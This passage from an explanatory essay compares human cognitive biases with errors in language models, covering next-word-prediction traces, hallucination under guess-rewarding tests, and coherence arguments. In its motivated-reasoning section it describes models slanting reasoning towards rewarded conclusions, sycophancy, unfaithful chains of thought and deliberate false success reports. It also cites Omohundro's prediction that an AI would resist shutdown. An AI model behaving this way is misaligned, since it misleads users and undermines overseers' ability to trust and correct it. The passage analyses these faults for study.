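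Gigerenzer also denied that several of the classic biases were errors at all. *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991) disputes the standard by which they were judged errors. Some statisticians hold that probabilities apply only to repeated events, and on that view no answer about one woman called Linda can break a law of probability. He also argued that the experimenters had put their questions in an unnatural form, because people learn about the world from individual cases rather than percentages. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave people problems like the medical test described earlier. People reasoned correctly in 16% of cases when the problems used percentages, and in 46% when the problems used counts, as in the example of the town of 1,000 people.

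Kahneman and Tversky replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996). They pointed out that they had reported in 1983 that stating problems in counts reduces the conjunction fallacy, and that some biases survive the change. They also thought it extreme to refuse to apply probability to single events, since people hold beliefs about such events all the time. Kahneman later ran experiments with Ralph Hertwig, a colleague of Gigerenzer's, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Some versions of the Linda problem still produced the fallacy when stated in counts, and both men revised their positions.

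The two sides agree that heuristics usually work and sometimes fail. Gigerenzer's approach adds a way to predict when they will fail, by comparing the environment a heuristic suits with the one where someone is using it. The dispute over standards is harder to settle, and it comes up again below in the discussion of models that guess.

### Resource rationality

Environments are only half of the explanation, because thinking also takes time and effort. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020), propose that people come close to using the best heuristic available to a mind with their limits. The best heuristic h is the one that maximises

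expected utility of the result of using h − expected cost of the computation h requires.

A heuristic that maximises this difference can still produce systematic errors. Anchoring is their main example. Suppose someone starts from an anchor 40 units away from the right answer, each step of thought halves the remaining gap, and the effort of each step is as bad as an error of 3 units. The first three steps are worth taking because they shrink the gap by 20, 10 and 5 units. A fourth would remove only 2.5 units, so the best policy is to stop after three, which leaves an error of 5 units towards the anchor.

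This account predicts that people will anchor less when thinking takes little effort or mistakes have serious consequences. The wheel-of-fortune experiment does not fit this prediction well, since paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect there. Critics also object that a theorist who is free to choose how heavily to weigh effort and error can make almost any behaviour look optimal. This objection is weaker for language models, because researchers can measure how much computation a model uses and often know what its developers trained it to do.

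### What next-word prediction leads one to expect

Griffiths also co-wrote the most detailed attempt to apply this reasoning to language models, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). The paper starts from the psychologist John Anderson's proposal that a mind's goal, environment and computational limits define the problem it has to solve. For a language model, these are predicting the next word, a vast sample of Internet text and the design of the neural network. "Autoregression" is the technical name for next-word prediction, and the "embers" are the traces it leaves when a model does something else. McCoy and colleagues compare these traces to human back pain, which biologists attribute partly to walking upright on a spine that evolved for four legs.

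They derive their predictions from Bayes' rule. A model that continues a text looks for the output that is most probable given the input, and

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

The last term is the probability of the output as a piece of text, whatever the question was. It should not matter in a task with only one correct answer, such as decoding a cipher, because the first term on the right is zero for every other answer. But a model's estimates are never perfect, so the model gives some wrong answers a little probability. Suppose a coded sentence contains the word "chanted", and the model's reading of the code favours "chanted" over "changed" by 9 to 1. If "changed" is 20 times as likely in a sentence of that kind, the combined odds favour "changed" by 20 to 9, and the model gets the word wrong.

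A model should therefore do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text. It should also do better on tasks that are common on the Internet, because its estimates will be less noisy where it has seen more examples. McCoy and colleagues expected the probability of the input to matter less, since a network can often handle a new input that resembles old ones.

They set 11 tasks, most of which a short, fixed procedure can solve, for five models: GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0, Claude 3 and Llama 3. These are some of GPT-4's results:

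| Task | What varied | Accuracy, likely or common version | Accuracy, unlikely or rare version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a simple cipher | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | Probability of the answer | 83% | 2% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | How common the variant is | 42% | 23% |
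| Encoding a sentence in a cipher | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

The cipher in the first and last rows is rot-13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. People use it in online forums to hide spoilers. A shift of 12 places is no harder to decode, but it is more than 100 times rarer in Internet text. When McCoy and colleagues tried all 25 possible shifts, GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages at shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, and fewer than 3% at every other shift. Claude 3 decoded some of the rare shifts but also did especially well at 13. The models also counted the items in lists more accurately when the right answer was a multiple of 10, because people write round numbers more often.

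No known human bias would lead us to expect the results on shifts, because someone who can decode a shift of 13 can decode a shift of 12 in the same way. Other errors in the study look more human. When the researchers replaced one word of a sentence with a grammatical but unlikely one, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 restored the more likely word more often than they gave the right one, a mistake a tired proofreader might also make.

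McCoy and colleagues claim that one version of a task is harder for a model than another, not that the model cannot do it. They mostly asked for an answer without any reasoning. They also left out the effects of instruction tuning, arguing that next-word prediction takes up far more of the training. They concede that other training objectives would probably produce the same effects, since any system that models text will be sensitive to how probable the text is. The experiments therefore support explaining the errors by statistical learning from text, of which next-word prediction is only one form.

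### Reasoning models

Reasoning models offer a test of this explanation because their developers also reward them for correct answers. If errors follow from training, the new reward should remove some of them, but some errors caused by the original training task should remain. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of their earlier study with o1-preview, which OpenAI had released that September.

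The difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. On forming acronyms, o1-preview scored 100% when it had to use the first letter of each word and 99.9% when it had to use the second. But the researchers suspected that the tasks had become too easy to show a difference, so they made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with "i", the model was substantially better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. On ciphers, it handled shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the answer was a likely sentence, but did better at 13 when the answer was less likely.

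The probability of the answer still affected accuracy, even on the original tasks. When o1-preview decoded ciphers, its accuracy rose from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. The number of tokens in its chain of thought, which OpenAI reported while hiding the text, gave a second measure of difficulty. The model generally used more tokens when the answer was improbable. It also used far more for some rare tasks than for their common versions, including the acronym task, where accuracy was almost the same on both.

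Both halves of the prediction held, but on one model that newer ones have long since replaced. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a system could avoid these errors by running code for the parts of a task that do not require judging probabilities, and many current systems can run code. The view implies that errors will change when developers change the training or the tools, so any particular error need not last.

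### Why models invent facts

A similar argument explains a more damaging error. In May 2025, the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace them to two stages of training.

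In the first stage, a model learns to imitate the distribution of its training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that producing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. Any language model can do the telling apart, because one can look up the probability it gives to a statement and count the statement as true if that probability exceeds a threshold. If the method often fails, the model must be giving substantial probability to false statements, and it will sometimes produce them. Leaving out small corrections, the result is

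rate of false statements produced ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes in telling true from false,

where the mistakes are on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. The corrections are small when false alternatives far outnumber true ones and the model is calibrated, which here means roughly that its probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. The first stage of training pushes a model towards calibration.

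Birthdays are a hard case because they follow no pattern. A model cannot work out a birthday that is missing from its training text, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. The proportion of facts that appear exactly once in the text gives an estimate of how many never appear, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should invent at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives. This holds even if every sentence in the text is true, and the proof does not depend on next-word prediction. Hallucination is not inevitable, however, because a program that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent anything.

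Later training could in principle move a model towards that behaviour. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often does not, because developers work to improve scores on tests that reward guessing. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. A model that has probability p of being right can expect to earn

p − (1 − p)c

by answering. This is more than 0 when p is greater than c/(1 + c). If wrong answers cost nothing, the threshold is 0, so any guess with some chance of being right beats admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer costs 1 point, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above 50%. With c = 3 the threshold is 75%, and with c = 9 it is 90%.

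Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave it partial credit. Students bluff in exams because a guess might earn marks and a blank won't, so a model and a student can make the same error because they face the same scoring rule, whatever else they have in common. Gigerenzer's question about which standard to judge errors by also applies here, since an invented date is false even though guessing was the correct choice under the scoring rules of most tests.

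### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, measures guessing with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in late October, gave rates of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at their highest reasoning settings, compared with 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon. Three weeks later, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at the highest setting.

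The October results also show that the scoring rule can change which model ranks first. Artificial Analysis subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which amounts to setting c = 1. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 54. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, which, given its 50% rate, implies that it answered about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly. Opus 5.5 would lead by about 65 to 58 if wrong answers carried no penalty, but Carbon would lead by about 44 to 13 if each wrong answer lost 3 points.

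Models do not always guess less as they learn more. The benchmark's page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists a guessing rate of 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a small model, far below the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra. This fits the idea that guessing depends on what developers reward, but does not confirm it, because the leading developers all compete on similar tests and their models still guess at very different rates. To explain these differences, outsiders would need to know how each company rewarded its models. The rate also counts every wrong answer as a guess, though some may repeat falsehoods common in the training text.

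Kalai and colleagues propose changing the main tests instead of adding more tests for hallucination. Each question would state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model could determine how confident it should be before answering. Artificial Analysis (2026) took a small step in this direction in the October version of its overall model ranking, where avoiding hallucination counts for 5% of the score and accuracy on the same questions counts for 10%.

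### The warning against anthropomorphism

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that human psychology is the wrong place to begin. People predict each other partly by imagining themselves in each other's place. This works because human brains share a common design, and it comes so naturally that people do it without noticing. Yudkowsky illustrated how this habit fails with nonhuman minds by describing the cover of an old science-fiction magazine, on which a monster from another planet carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had not asked why a creature that evolved separately would find her attractive. Yudkowsky argued that human minds occupy a tiny part of the range of possible minds, and that two AI systems could differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia.

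Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with motives, but the argument applies equally to errors. The "Embers" paper contains a practical version of it. Tests designed for people show how models resemble people, so a researcher who uses only those tests could conclude that models are more human than they are, and would not discover that a shift of 12 is harder for a model than a shift of 13. Comparing models with people can also make a model look worse than it should. The preprint of the same study, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), notes that decoding rot-13 at all is a remarkable feat for a system that learned to predict words.

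### Human text as part of the environment

Those who prefer the human catalogue can reasonably reply that human habits are part of a model's environment, because people wrote most of the text on which language models train and rate many of their answers. Yudkowsky wrote a decade before large language models and was not considering systems that learn from human writing. If the inheritance argument is right that biases leave traces in text, an account based on training predicts that models will reproduce those biases.

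The two views therefore often predict the same error. Jones and Steinhardt presented their test of squaring and adding as a case of the availability heuristic, but they could have made the same prediction from the statistics of code. Huang and colleagues combine the two views, attributing some of the biases in their benchmark to human writing and others, including a tendency to pick the first option in a list, to the training process. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 picked the first option about 78% of the time on opinion questions, where chance would give 37%. Prompts that warned against bias greatly reduced this tendency but made errors of judgement such as anchoring slightly worse. This difference would make sense if the two kinds of error had different origins, but Huang and colleagues did not test where either came from, and people who fill in written surveys also favour options near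 the top.

The views make different predictions where human habits and training rewards differ. An account based on training predicts errors that people do not make, as with the ciphers. It also predicts that a bias can appear or disappear when developers change what they reward, even if the training text stays the same. The omission bias that Llama 3.1 seems to have acquired in chatbot training may be an example. On this account, models should also lack any human bias that leaves no trace in text or ratings and that no training reward would produce. Finding such a bias in a model would be evidence for a similarity that training does not explain.

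An explanation based on training, like one chosen from a long list of biases, can be made to fit almost any error. The Internet contains so much text that someone can usually find a matching pattern after the fact. McCoy and colleagues avoided this problem for ciphers by counting how often each shift occurs in a large collection of web text. Such counts are harder to make for a bias like framing, because nobody knows exactly which sentences to count. They are harder still for commercial models, because developers seldom publish their training text or the rewards they use.

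## The view that rewarded conclusions can bias a model's reasoning

Knowing which answers training rewards helps to predict a model's answers, but it does not explain how the reward affects pages of reasoning written beforehand. The reward might affect only the final answer, or it might also bias the reasoning, so that the model searches harder for points in favour of the rewarded answer and gives them more weight. Some AI researchers call this motivated reasoning. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) takes its definition from Kunda, in which the reasoner has a desired outcome in mind and works towards it, for example by stressing the reasons for it and playing down the reasons against it.

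Motivated reasoning arguably carries over to machines better than most other cognitive biases. The usual explanations of anchoring, framing and dissonance rely on limited effort or emotion, which models share only partly or not at all. Kunda's account requires only a conclusion the reasoner favours in advance, some freedom in what to consider, and a need to make the result look reasonable. Training by reward could produce all three in a model. On this view, models would err towards whatever their developers rewarded, even where people lean the other way.

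### How reward can slant reasoning

A model might test its own new method of cleaning data for a forecasting program. The test is sound, and the forecasts get slightly worse. A user then asks the model to review the experiment. If raters in earlier training preferred good news in such reviews, the model would have been rewarded whenever it concluded that a method worked.

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable, including their reasoning, even if the score depends only on the conclusion. One-sided reasoning can therefore spread without being rewarded directly if it reaches the rewarded conclusion more often. Suppose a model is rewarded for reviews that conclude "it works". At first, half of its reviews are one-sided and reach that conclusion 90% of the time, while the other half are balanced and reach it 50% of the time. One-sided reviews then make up 0.45/(0.45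 + 0.25), or 64%, of the rewarded reviews. If each round of training reproduced the mix of reviews rewarded in the previous round, 95% would be one-sided after five rounds. Real algorithms are more complicated, but they also strengthen whatever tends to come before a reward.

The same process favours sound reasoning when the reward depends on getting the right answer, as with a mathematics problem that has a known solution. This resembles an accuracy goal. A directional goal should develop only where the reward depends on the model reaching a particular conclusion, true or not. Many real rewards mix the two, because raters and automatic tests don't always identify the right answer.

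### The parts of Kunda's account in a model

The goal is a wish in a person, but in a model it would be a tendency produced by training or by an instruction, such as a request to argue for one side. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader (whatever scores its output) rewards. They note that a model can consistently earn high rewards without representing reward at all. The model in the example might favour "it works" because it predicts that a grader will reward that conclusion, or because training has made such reviews habitual. Changing its beliefs about the grader should remove the slant in the first case but not the second.

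Selective search has a counterpart in models that is easier to find. A model searches selectively when it raises some considerations in its chain of thought and leaves out others. An agent, meaning a model that can use tools, also chooses which files to open, which checks to run and when to stop. It might run ten checks on a test that failed and none on an earlier trial that went well. An early bias can grow because later steps build on it.

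Research on people suggests where to look for this bias in a model. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reports that people remember welcome information better than unwelcome information, but that the average effect is small and varies widely between studies. Attention is also an ambiguous sign of bias, since someone may study unwelcome evidence closely in order to rebut it. The paper finds the clearest sign of bias in how people evaluate evidence once they have it. A model could therefore mention every relevant fact and still be reasoning towards a favoured conclusion.

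The need for justification is the least certain part of the comparison. Kunda argues that people need a case that would convince a neutral observer. A model often has real observers, because users read its reasons and raters prefer well-argued answers. But if a computer scores only the final answer, the model doesn't have to convince anyone. It may still produce a plausible case simply because the texts it learned from usually give reasons that fit their conclusions.

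In people, too, the need to justify a conclusion may not come entirely from having an audience. The online essay *Why Motivated Reasoning?* points out that people make excuses even when the listener would clearly prefer an apology. Whatever its source, this need limits the bias. Hutmacher and colleagues note that motivated reasoning seems most common where information is ambiguous. By analogy, the model should find it easier to explain away a slight worsening of the forecasts than a complete collapse.

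### Whether a machine's reasoning can be motivated

The word "motivated" suggests feelings, but a definition can do without them. A system engages in motivated reasoning towards a conclusion if:

- something other than evidence for the conclusion makes the system favour it;
- this influence changes which considerations the system takes up, or how much weight it gives them; and
- the same evidence would have led the system to a different judgement if the influence had favoured the opposite conclusion.

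This definition is functional because it concerns what a state does, not what it is like to be in it. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) says that models do not hold beliefs in the human sense, and it similarly defines their confirmation bias as a tendency to amplify what a prompt presupposes, even when the presupposition is misleading.

The condition about considerations and weight keeps the definition from being too broad. Suppose engineers set a spam filter to let doubtful messages through because losing a real message is worse than seeing an advertisement. The filter favours one verdict for reasons unrelated to the evidence, but it does not meet the definition because it processes every message in the same way.

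*Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) presents a mathematical model of human motivated reasoning that works rather like the filter. In the model, the mind first calculates the probability of each hypothesis by Bayes' rule and then accepts the one with the highest expected value, much as Pascal argued that belief in God was a good bet. In one example, someone gives climate change a probability of 20% after seeing the evidence. Accepting it is worth 10 to this person if it is true and 2 if it is false, so its expected value is (10 × 0.2) + (2 × 0.8) = 3.6. If accepting that climate change is a hoax has an expected value of only 2, the person ends up believing in climate change. A computer could easily do this calculation. But the values enter only after the mind has weighed the evidence, whereas in Kunda's account the goal affects the weighing.

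Critics can object that "motivated" means nothing without a desire or a self-image to protect. Rigoli gives them some support by reserving "belief" for conscious states. On that usage, a giraffe can't believe there is food in a tree, and a model that is not conscious couldn't have motivated beliefs. This problem is partly a matter of wording, and defining motivated reasoning in terms of judgements and outputs avoids it.

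The point about self-image is stronger. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, the communication scholar Christopher Carpenter has argued that even apparently narrow motives work through the self-concept. On his account, a coffee drinker resists bad news about coffee because drinking it is part of who they are, not just because they enjoy it. Research on cognitive dissonance also suggests that self-image matters. Kunda reports that people's attitudes shift after they freely choose to do something with foreseeable bad consequences, but not if the experimenters give them another way to restore their self-image. If all human motivated reasoning protects the self, a model without a self does something different.

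One reply is that even in people, these biases may not depend on the self. Hutmacher and colleagues cite experiments by Palminteri and others that found similar biases in abstract learning tasks unrelated to the self, although Palminteri and Lebreton leave open whether the mechanism is the same. Kunda's definition also covers any preference about the outcome of reasoning. The better reply is that the functional notion makes predictions. More thought should reduce a bias that comes from too little thought, but if the bias comes from a directional goal, more thought may only produce more arguments for the favoured conclusion, and reversing the reward should reverse the error.

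The objection does hold against anyone who infers that models share the human mechanism. Boosting a person's self-image can reduce the effects of dissonance, but the functional definition doesn't imply that praising a model would make its reviews fairer.

### Sycophancy, misreported reasons, deception and plain error

Several other faults can produce the same wrong answer. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a paper on models that judge the work of other models, discusses some of them together under the heading "Deference and motivated reasoning". These faults overlap but have different causes and need different remedies. In every case in the table, the model wrongly tells the user that its data-cleaning method works.

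| Fault | How the model reaches or gives the wrong answer | What should change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning | It searches for flaws in the failed test, finds some minor ones, never examines the earlier success as closely, and concludes that the method works | Training that rewarded finding failures |
| Sycophancy | The user says that the method surely works, and the model agrees | A user who says that the method surely failed |
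| A chain of thought that misreports the cause | A note in the files lists "success" as the expected answer; the model follows it but cites only the statistics | Removing the note, which the chain of thought never mentions |
| Deliberate deception | It works out that the method failed and reports success so that the user will continue the project | Removing whatever the model would gain from the false report |
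| Plain error | It confuses two columns of results and reads a fall in accuracy as a rise | Clearer labels, whatever the reward or the user's opinion |

In sycophancy, the user supplies the favoured conclusion. A sycophantic model may even give up a correct answer when the user confidently disputes it. Agreeing with the user can still be reasonable. For example, a user who watched an experiment may know something that is missing from the files the model is reviewing, and a good reviewer would treat that user's opinion as evidence. Agreement becomes sycophantic when the model gives the opinion more weight than the user's knowledge justifies.

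Sycophancy and motivated reasoning can occur together or separately. A model does both when the user's opinion biases its search for evidence. If it simply replies that the user is right, without any reasoning, it is only being sycophantic. A model that developers have rewarded for reporting good news might defend its method against a user who doubts it, which is motivated reasoning without sycophancy.

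Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. Howe and Carroll distinguish faithfulness, which is about whether a model "says what it thinks", from motivated reasoning, which is about whether it "thinks what it wants to think". Motivated reasoning can be faithful, as when a one-sided review accurately records a one-sided process. A chain of thought can also be unfaithful without motivated reasoning, for example if a model writes a balanced review that has no effect on its answer, which came from a note in the files.

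Deception is harder to separate from motivated reasoning, because both may produce the same text. They differ in whether the model still internally represents that the method failed. One test would be to ask the model to predict the result of repeating the experiment, and reward it only for accuracy. A deceptive model would have a reason to predict another failure, unless it was continuing the deception, whereas a model whose reasoning had led it to believe the method works should predict success.

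### How Bayes' rule alone can drive two reasoners apart

Even a clear slant in how someone treats evidence does not prove that a goal caused the slant. People who want different things usually also believe different things, and even someone with no preference should judge surprising evidence more critically than expected evidence.

Suppose that two reviewers read a report that the data-cleaning method failed. Both think it equally likely that the tester was careful, and right 90% of the time, or was guessing, and right 50% of the time. Before reading the report, the optimist gave the method a 90% chance of working and the sceptic gave it 10%. A careful tester would rarely report a failure if the optimist is right about the method. For the optimist, the chance of such a report is (0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.18 from a careful tester and 0.50 from a guesser, so the probability that the tester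 was careful falls from 50% to

0.18 / (0.18 + 0.50) ≈ 26%.

For the sceptic, a careful tester had an 82% chance of reporting a failure, so the probability that the tester was careful rises to 0.82/(0.82 + 0.50), or about 62%. The optimist now thinks the tester was probably careless, while the sceptic thinks the tester was probably careful. Both have followed Bayes' rule exactly, and neither need care whether the method works, even though their disagreement looks like motivated reasoning.

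The same report can move two people's estimates in opposite directions if they trust its source differently. Suppose two reviewers each think there is a 50% chance that a system works, and a tester reports that it failed. A reviewer who thinks the tester is right 80% of the time will lower that estimate to 20%, while one who thinks the tester is right only 40% of the time will raise it to 60%.

*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* shows that, in a natural model of belief with both accuracy and directional motives, every motivated reasoner has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent" who holds identical beliefs after any evidence. Collecting more data on their beliefs therefore would not distinguish them. For example, suppose someone starts with no information either way but always multiplies the odds of the conclusion they want by 4. After any evidence, their belief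 matches that of an unmotivated person who started with odds of 4 to 1. Asking for their opinions beforehand would not help, because both would say 80%. So comparing how people with different politics react to the same news cannot reveal a motive, and finding a Bayesian explanation for someone's reaction does not rule one out.

Models have the same problem, because they can learn facts as well as goals from rewards. If faulty code caused most of the failed tests in a model's training, the model would learn to suspect the code whenever a test failed. When it later defends its own method by blaming the code, it could be making a reasonable inference from experience, even if it is wrong in that case.

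### What would show a directional goal

Researchers can make two exact copies of a model, which they cannot do with a person, and reward the copies for opposite conclusions. If the copies then weigh the same evidence differently, the difference must come from the training. Howe and Carroll used opposite rewards on the same questions. Højmark and colleagues used further training to give copies of a model opposite beliefs about what their grader rewarded. They chose training because a model that read the grader's preference in a prompt might disbelieve it, or recognise a test and behave accordingly.

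Opposite rewards could still leave the copies with different priors, so a researcher should also ask both copies factual questions that bear on the case, such as how often failed tests have faulty code or how reliable a given tester is. Ideally, the copies would agree on the answers and disagree only when a rewarded conclusion was at stake.

*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) describes an experiment by the economist Michael Thaler that removes the influence of priors in a different way. Each person first gives a median estimate, the number that they think the truth is equally likely to lie above or below. They are then told, by a source that may be wrong, that the truth is above or below that number. By their own estimate both messages are equally likely to be true, so neither is a reason to trust the source more. People still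 tended to trust the messages they wanted to hear. An experimenter could ask a model for its median estimate of how much the data-cleaning method helps, and then compare its trust in "more than that" and "less than that". The estimate would have to be stable across repeated attempts, or the two messages would no longer be equally likely.

Little and Nunnari varied the order in which people received information. Under Bayes' rule, the order in which someone learns a set of facts should not affect their final belief. But a goal can bias how someone reads evidence only if they have that goal while reading. Little and Nunnari randomly assigned people to argue for or against proposals from American ballots. Among those who learned their side after reading the evidence, people arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposal than people arguing against. Among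 those who learned their side beforehand, the difference was nearly 12%. Order made no such difference in a similar experiment where people only learned which party's politicians supported a proposal. It did matter in older studies that Kunda reviews, where people who expected to justify their beliefs to others were less biased, but only if they learned of this before they saw the evidence.

The order test suits language models in one respect, because in the usual design the network processes each token using only the tokens before it, so an instruction placed after the evidence cannot affect the first reading. But a model can go back over the evidence in its chain of thought, which might hide the effect of a real goal. The order of text also affects models for reasons unrelated to goals. For example, they tend to choose the first option in a list. A fair test would need a control that moves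 a neutral instruction of the same length from the end to the beginning.

Finally, the reasoning has to contribute to the bias. If a model favours its own method just as strongly when it answers without reasoning first, the reward may have changed only its answer, and its arguments may not affect that answer. The case for motivated reasoning would be stronger if the bias grew as the model reasoned, and if replacing its one-sided list of considerations with a balanced one changed its conclusion.

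## The view that advanced AI should be modelled as a rational agent

Many economists and AI researchers model an advanced AI as an ideal agent that maximises expected utility. They expect further development to remove most of its departures from that ideal, so they consider human biases a poor guide to future systems. A system that chooses differently when someone rewords the options will sometimes give up things it wants, and a more capable system should do so less often.

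In 2015, the computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman described AI research as an attempt to build *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory, and suggested that the theory might fit machines better than it fits people. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (2023), Naudé also treats expected utility theory as a decision theory that designers could build into AI systems.

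### Pressure towards coherence

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that AI systems able to improve themselves would come to represent their goals as utility functions and try to approximate rational economic behaviour, even if nobody designed them to. His argument starts from the waste that circular preferences cause. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of someone who prefers being in Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ever ending up better off by their own standards.

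Omohundro thought markets and evolution reduce such faults, because rivals profit from them. But rivals can only exploit the faults they have found. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself could look for all its faults, including those nobody has exploited yet, and he expected it to remove them if this was "not too expensive". He predicted from this, for example, that even a robot built only to play chess would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, because an unplugged robot wins no more games.

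*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) makes a similar argument about dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy would do better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. In one example, a hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. An administrator who pays for the transplant and turns down the machine could have saved two more lives and kept $900,000. To avoid all such waste, the administrator has to behave as if a life had a single price, whether or not they have one in mind. They must accept options within the remaining budget that save lives for less than that price and reject options that cost more per life. This waste can occur without an opponent trying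 to exploit the administrator.

Yudkowsky presents this as one of a large family of results that all lead to probabilities and utilities. The general idea, according to Arbital's reference page *Coherence theorems*, is that an agent must be using a dominated strategy if its behaviour can't be described as following a consistent ranking of outcomes.

### Three uses of the baseline

People who call the rational agent a baseline may use it to predict what a system will do, to approximate its behaviour, or to measure its errors. The table shows how these uses differ for an AI system that buys supplies for a hospital.

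| Use | Example of a claim | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The system will change supplier as soon as another one offers the same gloves for less | It stays with the dearer supplier |
| Approximation | The system usually spends within a few per cent of the lowest possible cost | It often overspends by much more |
| Yardstick | The system spent $40,000 more than it needed to last year | The hospital also wanted something the calculation left out, such as reliable delivery |

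Omohundro's claim about the chess robot is a prediction, whereas Tversky and Kahneman used the same theory as a standard to show how far people fall short of it. A standard can be useful even if no system ever meets it, so evidence that AI systems are irrational does not count against using the theory as a standard. However, applying it requires knowing what the system, or its owner, is trying to achieve.

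Researchers also use the rational-agent model as a working assumption without believing the arguments for it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) assumes that AI agents maximise expected utility because this is the standard assumption in the field, but he is sceptical that competition or training will produce such agents.

### From a money pump to a maximiser

The best-known argument for coherence is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap that gives it something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C in return for A and $1, and the agent accepts. It then accepts B in return for C and $1, and finally A in return for B and $1. After three swaps it holds A again and is $3 poorer.

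This pump works on an agent that considers each offer separately. An agent that knew it would get exactly these three offers could reason backwards from the last one. It would see that if it swapped C for B, it would then swap B for A and end up with A, $3 poorer. It would rather have C and be $1 poorer, so it would accept the first offer and refuse the second. Defenders of coherence have therefore tried to design sequences of trades that exploit even an agent that knows every offer in advance.

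Even a pump that always worked would show only that circular preferences are costly. To conclude that advanced AI will maximise expected utility, one has to assume that:

- the system has preferences, and these stay the same from one trade to the next;
- breaking any of the four axioms of expected utility theory, and not just transitivity, exposes the system to a sure loss;
- the system cannot avoid these losses except by obeying the axioms;
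- the losses are large enough, and the repairs cheap enough, for developers, competitors or the system itself to bring about the repairs; and
- a system with limited computing power can obey the axioms.

If all of this is true, the representation theorem implies that the system will behave as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. Anyone who wants to predict the system's behaviour must still learn something about its goals.

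Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that no theorem shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid sure losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from axioms about preferences and does not mention losses. "Dutch book" arguments do concern losses, since they describe sets of bets that are certain to cost the bettor money, but they constrain only the bettor's probabilities, not what the bettor wants. The complete class theorem, which defenders also cite, assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

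Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied with a short theorem that does start from losses. Suppose a system puts a price on every switch from one situation to another, and it never loses money overall on a round trip. If it would pay to move from x to y and from y to z, it must demand payment to move from z back to x. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences. It also assumes completeness, as Shah acknowledged, because the system must be able to price every switch.

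The continuity axiom has weaker support. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. The agent lowers its risk each time it pays, so it does not suffer a sure loss, though its choices may seem strange.

### Preferences with gaps

Completeness is the most disputed axiom. Thornley gives the example of someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If this person were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two equal piles of cash would make them prefer that pile. But they might still have no preference between the album and the egg plus a dollar. In that case they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete.

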